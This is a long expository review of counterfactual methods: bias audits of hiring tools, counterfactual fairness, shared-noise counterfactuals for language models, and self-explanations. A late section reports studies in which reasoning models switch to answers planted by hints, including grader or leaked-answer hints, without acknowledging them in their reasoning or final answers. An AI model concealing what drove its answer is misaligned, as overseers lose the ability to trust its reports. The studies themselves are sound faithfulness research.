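Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, presents a tool that changes more than the name. It sets a candidate's race, sex, age and close substitutes for them to the values of the favoured group, leaves the qualifications alone, and scores the candidate again. The test used census data about income in place of hiring decisions. Reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest shifts in score found 55% of the candidates harmed by the protected features, compared with 6% when cases were chosen by group membership. This result is less impressive than it sounds,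 because the same two scores determine both the size of the shift and whether a candidate counts as harmed.

The tool also needs someone to decide which features a fair employer may use. Barach treats age as protected in the income data but as legitimate in a second dataset, about criminal risk. Correcting the decisions the tool flagged brought the groups' selection rates closer, but not to legal parity, because permitted features such as education were correlated with group membership. The hard part of the applicant's question is whether to hold education fixed, because she might have gone to a different school if she had been of another race.

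### Counterfactual fairness

Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed a definition in 2017 that lets education change. A decision about a person is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group, with everything that group membership influences changed to match. Let A be the group, X the person's other features, U the background noise and Ŷ the model's output. For a person with features x in group a, fairness requires that

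P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every output y and every other group a′. Both sides describe the same person. On the left she keeps her group, and on the right she has another one.

To compute the right-hand side, the auditor needs a structural causal model of the person as well as a copy of the software. The model has equations for how group membership affects schooling, how schooling affects test scores, and so on. The auditor then applies Pearl's procedure, changing the group and keeping the person's noise terms fixed.

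Suppose an employer accepts anyone who scores at least 60 on a test. Scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, but average 60 in group A and 50 in group B, which has worse schools. The employer rejects an applicant from group B who scored 55. If her noise term, which put her 5 points above her group's average, stays the same, she would have scored 65 in group A and passed, so the rejection was unfair. But if people above average in one group would be equally far below average in the other (as in the second world of the credit advice example), she would have scored 55 in group A too, and the rejection was fair. Test scores from the two groups cannot rule this out, or the many less extreme possibilities in which only part of the noise carries over.

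Researchers usually assume that the noise stays the same between the actual and counterfactual cases. A simulation in *Minimax Optimal Regret for Causal Logistic Bandits with Counterfactual Fairness* (2026) uses the same two random draws to compute a feature of each person's actual and counterfactual selves. The assumption is true in a simulation because the equations are written that way, but real applicants' features don't come from equations that someone wrote. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) is unusually open about this problem. Its method preserves what experiments can test and has the analyst choose separately how the actual and counterfactual outcomes are linked, a choice the paper calls arbitrary and unfalsifiable.

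In the interview with Vovk and Shafer, Dawid warned against a counterfactual understanding of algorithmic fairness, but he said only that he was a little worried and gave no separate argument about fairness. He had just complained about Rubin's and Pearl's methods that when a quantity is not identifiable, "really you're just getting out some arbitrary assumptions you put in". That fairly describes the verdict on the applicant who scored 55, but it doesn't apply to re-running a stored model with a different name, because doing so requires no assumption about her life.

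Kusner and colleagues partly answer this by noting that a model is counterfactually fair, regardless of the noise, if it uses only features unaffected by group membership. A developer who knows which features those are needs no further equations. But race affects so much of life in a country like the United States that few useful features would be left.

In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, the law professor Issa Kohler-Hausmann calls the counterfactual model of discrimination "wrong". That model regards race as a treatment, like aspirin, that one could give to or withhold from otherwise identical people. Kohler-Hausmann objects that the model misunderstands what race is, whereas critics usually object that nobody can change a person's race. On this view, race consists partly of the social position that a person's other traits describe, so one could not swap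 it while leaving the rest of the person in place. If so, the question of what would have happened to the same applicant had she been White has no definite meaning, and no amount of data could answer it.

A common reply is that discrimination tests need to change only the race an employer perceives, and an auditor can do that. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, describe this as the predominant view and ask what an employer perceives. If the perception includes guesses about schooling or class, an auditor must decide whether those guesses are part of race before deciding what to hold fixed.

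Weinberger (2021), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race*, takes a middle position. Many experiments on discrimination change a signal of race rather than race itself, and ordinary causal methods can handle that. But whether something counts as a signal of race also depends on sociological and moral judgements. This seems right for software audits. An auditor can prove that replacing Lakisha with Emily changed an answer, but to call the change racial she needs to know something about American names and history.

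### Which counterfactuals an experiment can sample

Researchers in Pearl's tradition have been working out how much experiments can reveal about his counterfactual level. Shpitser and Pearl (2007), in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*, gave a procedure for deciding which counterfactual probabilities can be calculated from ordinary experiments. They assumed that nobody could directly sample outcomes from conflicting situations. Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025), in *Counterfactual Realizability*, quote Dawid's 2000 paper as another statement of this assumption, which they show is partly mistaken.

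They start from the rule that a unit, such as a person or an application, can go through a process only once. But if one feature feeds into several processes, an experimenter may be able to give each process a different value of it.

In one of their examples, software issues speeding tickets from camera footage. Red cars might get more tickets because other drivers react to the colour in ways that affect the red car's speed, or because the software penalises the colour itself. Giving drivers cars of random colours would measure both effects together. Auditors can instead isolate the software's effect by editing the colour in the footage, which leaves the speed unchanged. Changing the name on an application works the same way, since it changes the race the reader perceives but not the applicant's history.

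With unlimited ability to make such edits, an experimenter can sample a combination of outcomes exactly when it does not require the same variable under two different conditions. Observing both potential outcomes of one treatment for one person would require this, so Holland's fundamental problem follows as a special case. Raghavan and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data*, then proved that without further assumptions about the form of the equations, a counterfactual quantity is identifiable only if someone could in principle sample it with such edits. No experiment can therefore identify the correlation ρ in the aspirin example without such assumptions.

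Two decisions about the same person show most clearly what the edits add. Raghavan and Bareinboim imagine a college that uses one model to screen applicants for admission and another to screen them for financial aid. They want every applicant who passes the admission screening but fails the aid screening to be someone who would have failed it whatever their race. Suppose half the files are of type A and half of type B, and the models respond as follows.

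| | Black-sounding name | White-sounding name |
|---|---|---|
| **File A** | passes for admission, fails for aid | fails for admission, passes for aid |
| **File B** | fails for admission, passes for aid | passes for admission, fails for aid |

An ordinary experiment puts the same name on both copies of a file. With either kind of name, half the applicants pass the admissions screening and fail the aid screening, so the models look fair. Suppose the auditor instead gives the admissions model Black-sounding names and the aid model White-sounding ones. File A passes both screenings and file B fails both, so the share of applicants who pass for admission and fail for aid drops from half to zero. This shows that, in the ordinary experiment, every applicant with a Black-sounding name who passed for admission failed for aid because of the name.

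In simulations, Raghavan and Bareinboim trained 1,000 pairs of models to look fair in ordinary experiments, and nearly half still discriminated by more than 5 percentage points on the mixed-name measure. Models trained on that measure nearly always met the standard. The example assumes that only the name reveals race, an assumption they consider more plausible when applications are highly standardised.

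Dawid could accept nearly all of this. Somebody can actually send one name to the admissions model and another to the aid model, and the share of applicants who then pass for admission but fail for aid is a forecast of the result. The researchers call this share counterfactual because one applicant would have to be of two races at once, but the test only requires submitting the same file under two names.

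*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, November 2026) builds on their work and illustrates this point with a hospital where a physician and an AI tool each assess a patient's report of her health. A reporting system could show the physician the patient's current condition and show the AI tool the condition she might be in if she took up exercise. This doesn't change the patient's health, but it may change the assessments and therefore the treatment's outcome. The hospital can try different combinations of reports and keep the one that works best. Although Park and Lee call these counterfactual actions, their method compares the expected outcomes of available actions, as Dawid recommends.

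They also stress that such an experiment requires an interface for changing what each assessor receives, and that an arrow in a causal diagram does not guarantee one. In hiring, the name field is such an interface. A writing style that hints at the applicant's background is much harder to edit without changing the content.

The rule that each unit goes through a process only once does not apply to an auditor who has a copy of the model. In slides about their work, Raghavan and Bareinboim say they are not considering simulators or open-source language models. The auditor can run the same file through her copy under both names, and so fill in the table of 1,000 applications. She could also have caught the college's two models by comparing their answers file by file. The rule still applies to human recruiters and to models that an employer has deleted.

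### What a regulator and an applicant need to know

A regulator deciding whether to ban a screening tool needs forecasts of how the tool will treat applicants and how employers would treat them without it. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit of such tools. Barach explains that the audit must report each group's selection rate and the ratios between these rates. Under the American four-fifths rule, a group's rate should be at least 80% of the rate of the group selected most often. These selection rates are averages over actual applicants, not adjusted for differences in schooling, and they involve no counterfactuals.

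Such ratios can miss a dependence on names. In Gao and colleagues' race test, the lowest ratio for any model was about 93%, and GPT-oss-120b's was about 99%. If the regulator wants to forbid tools from using names at all, it needs to compare the share of decisions that change with the name to the share that change when both names come from the same group. It can estimate both shares by re-running the tool on a sample of applications, and treat the results as forecasts for later applications.

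To award compensation, a court must decide whether discrimination caused a particular person's rejection. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software most large American companies use, must face class-action claims that the software discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. Suppose all 500 people rejected under the first name in the table of 1,000 applications sued. The name caused the rejection of 80 of them, or 16%. A court that knew only this percentage and asked whether the name more likely than not caused each rejection would dismiss every claim, including the 80 valid ones. Re-running each application under the other name would identify those 80, if the employer had kept the model and the files.

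To set the amount of compensation, a court would also have to ask whether the applicant, once past the screening, would have done well in the interview and beaten the other candidates. The court can estimate the probability of this from the hiring rate among similar applicants who passed, but nobody can observe how this applicant's interview would have gone.

The regulator and the court do not need to know how the applicant's whole life would have gone had she been of another race, because an employer is not usually liable for what her schools did. An employer that wants to allow for unequal schooling can forecast how well people with her score and her kind of schooling will do the job, and check the forecast against how the people it hires perform.

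## One answer from a language model: what it would have said to a different prompt

Chatbots in ordinary use make random choices, whereas the models in Gao and colleagues' hiring audit made almost none. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a program called the sampler draws one at random according to those probabilities. The model adds that token to the text and calculates again. The same prompt can therefore produce many different answers. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are, and at zero almost no randomness remains.

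Suppose an insurer lets a language model approve or refuse small theft claims. A claimant falsely adds that she had locked the door, and the model approves her claim. When the insurer finds out, it runs both versions of the claim thousands of times. The model approves 60% of the time with the lie and 50% without it, so such lies lead to 100 extra approvals per 1,000 claims. But to get its money back from this claimant, the insurer may have to show that the model would have refused her honest claim, and it can't establish that from the two percentages.

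### Keeping the random draws

In 2024, two groups independently proposed answering such questions with a same-noise counterfactual, which changes the prompt or the model but keeps the random draws of the original run. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues proposed it in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, and Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*.

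Both groups use a method of sampling called the Gumbel-max trick. The computer takes the logarithm of each token's probability, adds a separate random number to each, and picks the token with the highest total:

chosen token = the t with the largest value of log p(t) + u(t)

The random numbers u(t) come from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long tail on the right, so each token is chosen with exactly the probability the model gave it. The trick separates the model's calculation, which involves no chance, from the noise.

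In an invented example, someone asks a model for its favourite colour. The auditor then edits the prompt to ask for its favourite colour for a front door, keeping the noise the same.

| | Noise | Original probability | Original total | Edited probability | Edited total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Blue** | 0.4 | 0.50 | **−0.29** | 0.25 | −0.99 |
| **Purple** | 0.2 | 0.30 | −1.00 | 0.35 | −0.85 |
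| **Green** | 1.0 | 0.20 | −0.61 | 0.40 | **0.08** |

The model answered blue, and with the same noise it would have answered green to the edited prompt. If the edit had raised blue's probability and lowered the others, the model would have answered blue again. In general, another token can replace the original one only if its probability has risen relative to the original token's. Researchers call this property counterfactual stability.

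To apply the method to a whole answer, Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator at every token. They then change a word, restore the saved state for each later position, and let the model generate the rest. Reusing the same random seed would not be enough, because a seed fixes only the order of the random numbers, and a second run that begins partway through the answer would use the first number for a different token.

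Ravfogel and colleagues also handle text for which nobody saved the noise. At each position they draw a random total (score plus noise) for the token that appears in the text, then draw lower totals for all the other tokens. Subtracting the model's scores leaves noise values that could have produced the text. They use these values in the edited model, and draw fresh noise if its answer runs longer than the original. This recovers plausible noise rather than the actual noise, so repeating the procedure can give different answers.

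### What the method has found

Chatzi and colleagues tested their method on two small open models, Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct. In one example, Llama wrote a story about a Captain Lyra, who finds a magic island and ends up alone and full of regret. The researchers renamed her Maeve in the first sentence and had the model regenerate the rest. When they used new random draws, the story changed after a few words. When they reused the original noise, the next sentence stayed identical, but the plot later changed and Maeve was reunited with her lost love. Deleting the word "trusty" from the description of Lyra's ship changed only the last few words of the story.

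They then took many answers to 2,000 questions from real users and changed one random token in each. For both models and at every setting they tried, the regenerated text was closer to the original when they reused the same noise than when they drew new noise.

They also used the method to look for bias. They asked the models for census records of fictional people, changed each person's sex, and regenerated the fields that followed. In Llama's records, most men's incomes would have stayed the same or fallen if they had been women, and most women's incomes would have stayed the same or risen if they had been men. Men and women had the same median income in the original records, so comparing the medians would have missed this.

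The average change in income doesn't depend on sharing the noise, since enough fresh runs from the same starting records would give the same average. Sharing the noise reduces the number of runs needed for a precise estimate. The variance of the difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ), as in the aspirin example, except that here the auditor chooses ρ by choosing how to sample. If sharing noise raises ρ from 0 to 0.75, a quarter as many runs give the same precision. Dawid has no reason to object to this, since it is an efficient way of comparing two forecasts. The statement about *most* men, however, counts individual effects, so a different way of linking the two runs could change it.

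Ravfogel and colleagues changed the model and kept the prompt the same. They tested methods meant to alter one aspect of a model's behaviour without affecting the rest. MEMIT rewrites a fact stored in the model's weights, and steering shifts the model's internal activity as it writes, for example to make it more truthful. They also tested instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests. The researchers had the original models continue 500 random Wikipedia sentences unrelated to the intended changes, then regenerated the continuations with the altered models and the inferred noise.

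Every method changed some of the text. MEMIT changed the least, but it still changed 10–15% of the text when the researchers used it on GPT2-XL, an old and small model, to move the Louvre to Rome or koalas to New Zealand. Instruction tuning turned an Egyptian weightlifter into a squash player. When the researchers tried 75 sentences about the Louvre in Paris, only 54.6% of the new versions put it in Rome. Some of these also changed other details, and one changed the museum's founder from a Bernard le Gendre in 1308 to a Pope Hadrian in 1108.

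This is a good use of shared noise. An unaltered model given the inferred noise would reproduce each sentence exactly, so every difference must come from the alteration. With freshly drawn noise, even an unaltered model would produce different text. The size of the difference is harder to interpret, because one changed token alters the probabilities of all later ones. A tiny shift early in a sentence can therefore change the rest of it, so a 15% change in the text does not mean that 15% of the model's knowledge has changed.

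### A fresh run as the answer

Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that none of this machinery is needed to say what a model would have answered. One can simply give it the other prompt. If the original prompt was x, the original answer y and the edited prompt x*, then the probability that the model would have given some answer y* is

P*(y* | x, y, x*) = P(y* | x*)

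The original answer y does not appear on the right-hand side. In Beckers's theory, an observed outcome shows only what happened under the causes that were actually present. The causes of each token include all the text before it, including the prompt. If the prompt is different, no token in the imagined run has the same causes as a token in the real one, so the real answer provides no information about the imagined one.

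The formula applies only if the prompt is different. If the prompt is the same, the theory returns the original answer with certainty. Adding one comma therefore makes the original answer irrelevant, even if the comma barely changes any of the probabilities. This is easier to accept if the draws were pure chance than if they are recorded in a log file.

Beckers therefore asks how we should understand the sampler. On the idealised reading, each token is a matter of chance, so a fresh run gives the right distribution. On the literal reading, the sampler is deterministic code that produces random-looking numbers from a seed, so what the model would have said depends on that code and seed. The Gumbel method fits neither reading. It keeps track of the noise, as the literal reading requires, but replaces the sampler with a more convenient one, on the assumption that the result is still the same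 language model.

Beckers prefers the idealised reading because it is how developers intend their models to work. If the sampler takes its seed from the clock, then on the literal reading, what the model would have said to another prompt may differ between Tuesday and Wednesday, although nobody thinks the day matters.

### Three answers for one claimant

For the insurance claim, the probability of each combination of decisions depends on how the two runs are linked. The table gives these probabilities for three ways of linking them.

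| | Approves both versions | Approves only with the lie | Approves only without the lie | Refuses both | Chance it would have refused the honest claim, given that it approved the false one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared Gumbel noise** | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.17 |
| **Fresh run** | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| **Opposite coupling** | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.83 |

The last column is the probability of approving only with the lie, divided by 0.6. In every row the model approves 60% of false claims and 50% of honest ones, so nobody can tell the rows apart from ordinary runs, however many there are. The insurer has the same problem as the doctors, who do not know h. A court that asks whether the lie more likely than not made the difference would say no on the first row and yes on the last. On the middle row the probability is exactly 50%.

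The two approval rates limit the probability to between 0.17 and 0.83, a range still too wide to help the court. Beckers describes such probabilities as "entirely unbounded" when a deterministic model underlies the data, which goes too far here.

Ravfogel and colleagues know that ordinary runs can't establish their method, so they defend it with a model of choice that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. In that model, each option has a fixed score plus its own random noise, and the option with the highest total is chosen. If a language model chooses among more than two tokens in this way, the noise has to be Gumbel noise to produce the right probabilities. That theorem is correct, but it doesn't show that language models choose this way. Ravfogel and colleagues say that they are mainly following precedent. One can read the sampler's code in a real program, and it may work differently.

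Chatzi and colleagues tried a common alternative to the Gumbel sampler. It divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the tokens in a fixed order, giving each a stretch as long as its probability, then draws one random number and picks the token whose stretch contains it. When it reused the same noise, this sampler produced text closer to the original than fresh draws did, but less close than the Gumbel sampler did. The model and its probabilities were the same, so the difference came from the sampler.

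### Similar answers and explanations

Beckers accepts that shared noise is useful for some purposes, such as comparing the quality of several models with fewer runs, which Chatzi's group has since done. He objects to using it to explain answers, because a counterfactual explanation requires the output to change and counterfactual stability favours outputs that stay the same. In his extreme example, a model gives one of 1,000 equally likely answers, and editing the prompt leaves them all equally likely. Stability implies that the model would certainly have given its original answer to the edited prompt, although a fresh run would have only a one in a thousand chance of producing it.

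Although stability makes explanations harder to find, fresh runs can suggest false ones. Suppose the insurer changes the font of the claim, which has no effect, so the approval rate stays at 60%. A fresh run will still produce a refusal 40% of the time, and a careless auditor might conclude that the font mattered. With shared noise, an edit that has no effect on the probabilities never changes the answer. An auditor who uses fresh runs has to compare the refusal rates before and after the edit. The refusal rate is 50% without the lie and 40% with it. This comparison gives a kind of explanation, but of the model's tendency rather than the single approval.

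Beckers suggests a more selective rule, which he has not yet tested. It would count only answers that differ enough from the original, given the size of the edit, and that are at least as probable under the edited prompt as the original answer was under its own. By this rule the lie would not explain the approval at all, because the probability of refusing the honest claim is 0.5, lower than the 0.6 probability of approving the false one.

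### When the draws are in a log

The insurer may be able to do better by checking the log for the random number used in the decision. Suppose the sampler draws one number between 0 and 1 and approves the claim if the number is below the probability of approval. If the log shows 0.37, the model would have approved both versions, so the lie made no difference. If it shows 0.55, the model would have refused the honest claim. Either way, the insurer gets a definite answer instead of a probability of 0.17.

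Beckers considers the literal method impossible in practice because a language model doesn't record its own computation. But the software running it can, as Chatzi and colleagues showed by saving the state of the random number generator at each token. With such a record, the insurer has the kind of deterministic theory that Dawid thought would give clear answers to questions about past causes.

But the answer may depend on details that no court would care about. Suppose the programmer listed the more probable decision first to save time. With the lie, approval comes first and takes up the numbers from 0 to 0.6. Without it, if approval is even slightly less probable than refusal, refusal comes first and takes up the numbers from 0 to about 0.5. A draw of 0.37 then means that the model approved the false claim and would have refused the honest one, which is the opposite coupling in the table.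 The claimant's statement, the model's probabilities and the logged number are all unchanged, but she now owes the insurer money because the programmer listed the decisions in a different order.

If the model writes a paragraph of reasoning before it decides, the honest claim may make that paragraph one word longer. Every logged draw after that point is then used to choose a different token from the one it originally chose, so sharing the noise is little better than making new draws.

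Exact replay also requires the computer to calculate the same probabilities twice, and rounding differences can prevent this. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Companies usually process many users' prompts together in batches, and the software may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different probabilities at busy and quiet hours, even on the same machine.

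Such differences rarely change any given token, but an answer contains many tokens. If rounding changes one token in 10,000, an answer of 1,000 tokens has about a 10% chance of changing somewhere, and the text after that point may be quite different. Even at temperature zero, rounding can change an answer when two tokens are almost equally probable. Engineers can prevent this by making the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch, though this usually makes it slower. An auditor should still replay the original prompt first. If that doesn't reproduce the original answer, the auditor can't tell from a replay of the edited prompt what the edit would have done.

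### Beckers's compromise between Dawid and Pearl

Beckers's view of language models is part of a wider theory he sets out in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*. He accepts Dawid's complaint that Pearl adds hidden variables to a model just to make it deterministic. In Beckers's theory, a model should contain only variables that stand for something real, and any chance that remains once every real cause is included is part of the model. But he keeps counterfactuals, by treating the outcomes under different causes as independent. This assumption sets the unknown correlation ρ to zero and gives every counterfactual probability a definite value.

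The theory also rejects a common argument for determinism, that chance must disappear if the world is deterministic underneath. Suppose a hidden number from 1 to 100 fixes an outcome exactly, but the model records only whether the number is above 40. The outcome then looks random given what the model records. Adding the number to the model would restore determinism, but no further real variable at the model's coarser level would.

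Dawid briefly suggested the same assumption of independence in 2000, for cases in which all the relevant background factors are known, and returned to it with Monica Musio in 2022. So the proposal is a fair compromise in that each side has already accepted part of it. But it favors Dawid more than it seems to, because for a language model with a new prompt, the counterfactual probability equals the forecast for a fresh run, and an auditor who has the forecast learns nothing more from the counterfactual.

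The independence of the two outcomes is a convention. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* calls it an artefact of the representation, whose purpose is to make the outcomes that didn't happen irrelevant. It is hardly ever believable for patients or defendants, because their own traits influence both outcomes. Independence seems much more believable for a language model, because people built it and know everything that goes into it.

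But a logged random number is also real. By the theory's own standard, one could include it in the causal model, which would then be deterministic, and for real deterministic models the theory gives the same answer as Pearl's. Beckers leaves the number out because he considers it a detail of the implementation. That is reasonable if one wants to know how the language model tends to behave, but less so if one wants to know why it approved this claim. The compromise therefore settles what the counterfactual is only after one has decided whether the random draws belong to the system, and the insurer and the claimant may disagree about that.

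### Tokens and meanings in an agent's choices

Sharing noise between tokens can go wrong when the same token means different things. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) show this in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, using the example of an agent, a language model that chooses actions. The agent meets a bear in a text game and can face it (option 1), hide (option 2) or run away (option 3). It chooses option 2. Now suppose it had met a lion in the jungle instead, where option 2 is to face the animal. The noise that favoured the token "2" the first time will favour it again, so the method predicts that a cautious agent would have confronted the lion.

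Pona and colleagues instead carry over the meaning of the action. They label each action, for example as cautious or brave. From the observed label they infer the noise behind it, and use that noise to work out how likely each label is in the new situation. They then choose among the new actions in proportion to the model's probabilities and to how well each action fits the label. People can define the labels, or another language model can find them. The method needs only samples from the agent's model, not its internal scores.

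They compared the two methods on text that a model wrote before and after an alteration. For 250 short biographies by GPT2-XL, they steered the model from writing about men to writing about women. They also changed a word in prompts taken from Reddit comments and looked at the emotion in the text that followed. The table shows how often the most probable label changed.

| | Labels carried over | Token noise carried over |
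|---|---|---|
| **Profession in biographies, GPT2-XL** | 4% | 40% |
| **Emotion in comments, GPT2-XL** | 2% | 32% |
| **Emotion in comments, Llama-3.2-1B** | 5% | 37% |

When another language model found the labels, the gap was smaller but in the same direction. For the comments, the label changed 27% versus 54% of the time with GPT2-XL, and 41% versus 67% of the time with Llama.

These results show that the method carries the label over, as its designers wanted, because the test measures whether the label stays the same. They don't show that the method finds what the model would actually have written. Pona and colleagues also prove that averaging their counterfactuals over the noise recovers the model's ordinary probabilities. This is a sensible requirement, but it means that ordinary runs can't confirm or refute the method, just as with Gumbel noise. An auditor who cares about honesty rather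 than courage would choose other labels and might get a different answer for the same agent.

The bear example is persuasive because we think of the agent as a person. Someone who hides from a bear is probably cautious, so we would expect her to hide from a lion too. Her first choice is evidence about a character that we can't observe directly. With a stored model, the auditor can estimate the probabilities of hiding from a bear and from a lion by running it many times. If it hides from bears half the time, the auditor learns nothing more about what it will do when it meets a lion from seeing it hide once. If the agent remembers its earlier choices, they do matter, but they are then part of its input, and a re-run can include them.

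## A model's own account of what would have changed its answer

An auditor who edits a prompt has to guess which edits to try. She can also ask the model what would have changed its answer. If an insurer's language model refused a claim for €900, for example, it might answer that it would have approved a claim for €500. Researchers call this a self-generated counterfactual explanation. It resembles the explanations that lenders can compute for refused applicants, but the model writes it without searching over possible inputs.

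To check the answer, the auditor submits the claim again for €500. If the model now approves it, the explanation is valid. She should do this in a new conversation, since the model may otherwise approve the claim only because it has just said it would.

### Changes that models propose

Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, ran this check on seven models and six sets of tasks. In one example, Llama-3.1-70B solved a school maths problem about a parcel that starts at 2 pounds, triples in weight, gains 2 pounds and then doubles, which makes 16. The researchers asked the model to revise the problem so that the answer would be 25, and it changed the starting weight to 3 pounds. The correct answer to the new problem is 22, and the model answered 26 when given that problem afresh. A starting weight of 3.5 pounds would have given 25.

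Depending on the model, between 42% and 99% of the proposed changes had the predicted effect for film reviews, compared with 0% to 13% for maths problems. The maths range rose to between 17% and 86% when the researchers left the original exchange in view, probably because the models could then see the number they were supposed to reach.

The maths figures are weaker evidence about self-knowledge than they seem. The researchers told the models to give only the final number, so many of the failures may be arithmetic errors. A model that can't work out the answer to a problem also can't identify which problem would make it answer 25.

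Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, used simpler tasks and also asked whether the proposed change was as small as possible. In one task, seven models had to guess from a person's age and education whether she earned more than $50,000. The researchers ran each model on all 1,920 combinations of age and education, so they knew exactly where its answers changed. Two other tasks, about house prices and heart disease, worked the same way.

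When simply asked for a counterfactual, the models nearly always gave a valid one, but it was the smallest possible change in only 2.9% of cases. OpenAI's o3 gave a valid one every time. When asked what would make it value a house at more than $1.5 million, it proposed the largest house in the data 46% of the time. This is like telling the claimant that the insurer would have paid her if she had asked for one euro, which is true but teaches her almost nothing about what the limit is.

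When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the models usually changed too little. In the income task, the share of valid explanations fell from 97% to 36%. Unstable answers were not the main reason, at least for Llama 3.3 70B. For that model, 91% of the failed changes also failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. The reasoning models could also measure the size of a change almost perfectly. But in 30 samples of reasoning by a version of DeepSeek-R1, the researchers found no attempt to predict its own decision. The model wrote about the classifier as if it were another system. Instructing the model to predict itself raised validity only from 21% to 23%. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues point out that ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in a separate conversation.

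Larger models do better at an easier version of the task. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten models to edit film reviews and pairs of sentences so that their own classification would flip. Each doubling of model size was associated with a success rate about 12 percentage points higher. However, flipping a review doesn't take much self-knowledge, because changing "terrible" to "wonderful" will change almost any classifier's output.

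The researchers also tried having the models name the decisive evidence before editing it. The edits became smaller and overlapped more with the words that human readers had marked as important, but they tended to change fewer answers. The explanations therefore looked better to people but matched the models' behaviour less well. Newer models have since overtaken the ones used in all these studies, so the methods will probably stay useful longer than the reported percentages.

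### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Many models now write out a chain of thought before they answer, and readers draw counterfactuals from this explanation too. If the reasoning gives only chemical grounds for choosing answer C, a reader will assume that the model would have chosen C from the chemistry question alone. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues tested this assumption by adding features to prompts to push models towards particular answers. The models often gave those answers, and their reasoning did not mention the added features.

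In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a larger test of this kind on 12 reasoning models that anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, a written hint made the model switch to the hinted answer. Young used two methods to measure how often the reasoning acknowledged the hint. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The second searched for keywords and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

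| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| **The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation** | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| **A Stanford professor believes this answer** | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| **Data attached to the question contain this answer** | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| **The automatic grader expects this answer** | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| **Someone got this answer through unauthorised access** | 79.4% | 88.4% |
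| **All five** | 69.7% | 82.6% |

By the first method, the rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rates depend heavily on what counts as acknowledgement. In the row about the professor, the reasoning almost always mentioned the professor, but the judge classified it as relying on the professor's opinion in only about half the cases. The wording of the hints also matters. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 75%, whereas an earlier study with less explicit hints found 39%.

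People who use these models often see only the final answer, which usually doesn't mention the hint. In a rougher count based on keywords alone, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation can leave something out without misreporting. Any readable account of a huge calculation has to omit most of it. They had three small models answer the same hinted questions many times. For Gemma 3 4B, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned the professor in the hint was close to 90%. For the other two models, it stayed below 50%. When hints were hidden in the question's data or layout, extra attempts hardly raised the chance of a mention. They conclude that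 much of what hint tests count as unfaithful is only incomplete.

The distinction is sound, but repeated attempts are weak evidence for it. If each attempt has a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, at least one of 16 will do so about 89% of the time, but someone who reads only one attempt will usually not find out about the professor. A better argument is that reasoning which omits the hint may still affect the answer. When Zaman and Srivastava replaced such reasoning with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many of their settings.

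### Regenerating the reasoning from one sentence

Deleting all the reasoning doesn't show which part of it mattered. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, studied one sentence at a time. They had the model write the rest of its reasoning again 100 times from the point just before the sentence, and another 100 times from just after it. From the first set they kept only the runs in which a sentence with a different meaning had taken its place. The importance of the sentence is the distance between the two distributions of final answers:

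importance = Σ p′(a) log(p′(a)/p(a))

Here p(a) is the share of runs that end in answer a when the sentence is kept, p′(a) is the share when a different sentence replaces it, and the sum runs over all answers. If 80% of runs reach the right answer with the sentence and 30% without it, and all other runs reach the same wrong answer, the importance is 0.3 log(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 log(0.7/0.2), or about 0.58. The importance is zero if replacing the sentence doesn't change the shares.

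The researchers applied this to 20 pieces of reasoning by a 14-billion-parameter model about ten hard maths problems. The sentences that mattered most set out a plan or cast doubt on an earlier step. An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer, had made the calculations look most important. But earlier sentences may already have settled which calculations the model will do, so it often does the same ones when restarted from just before them.

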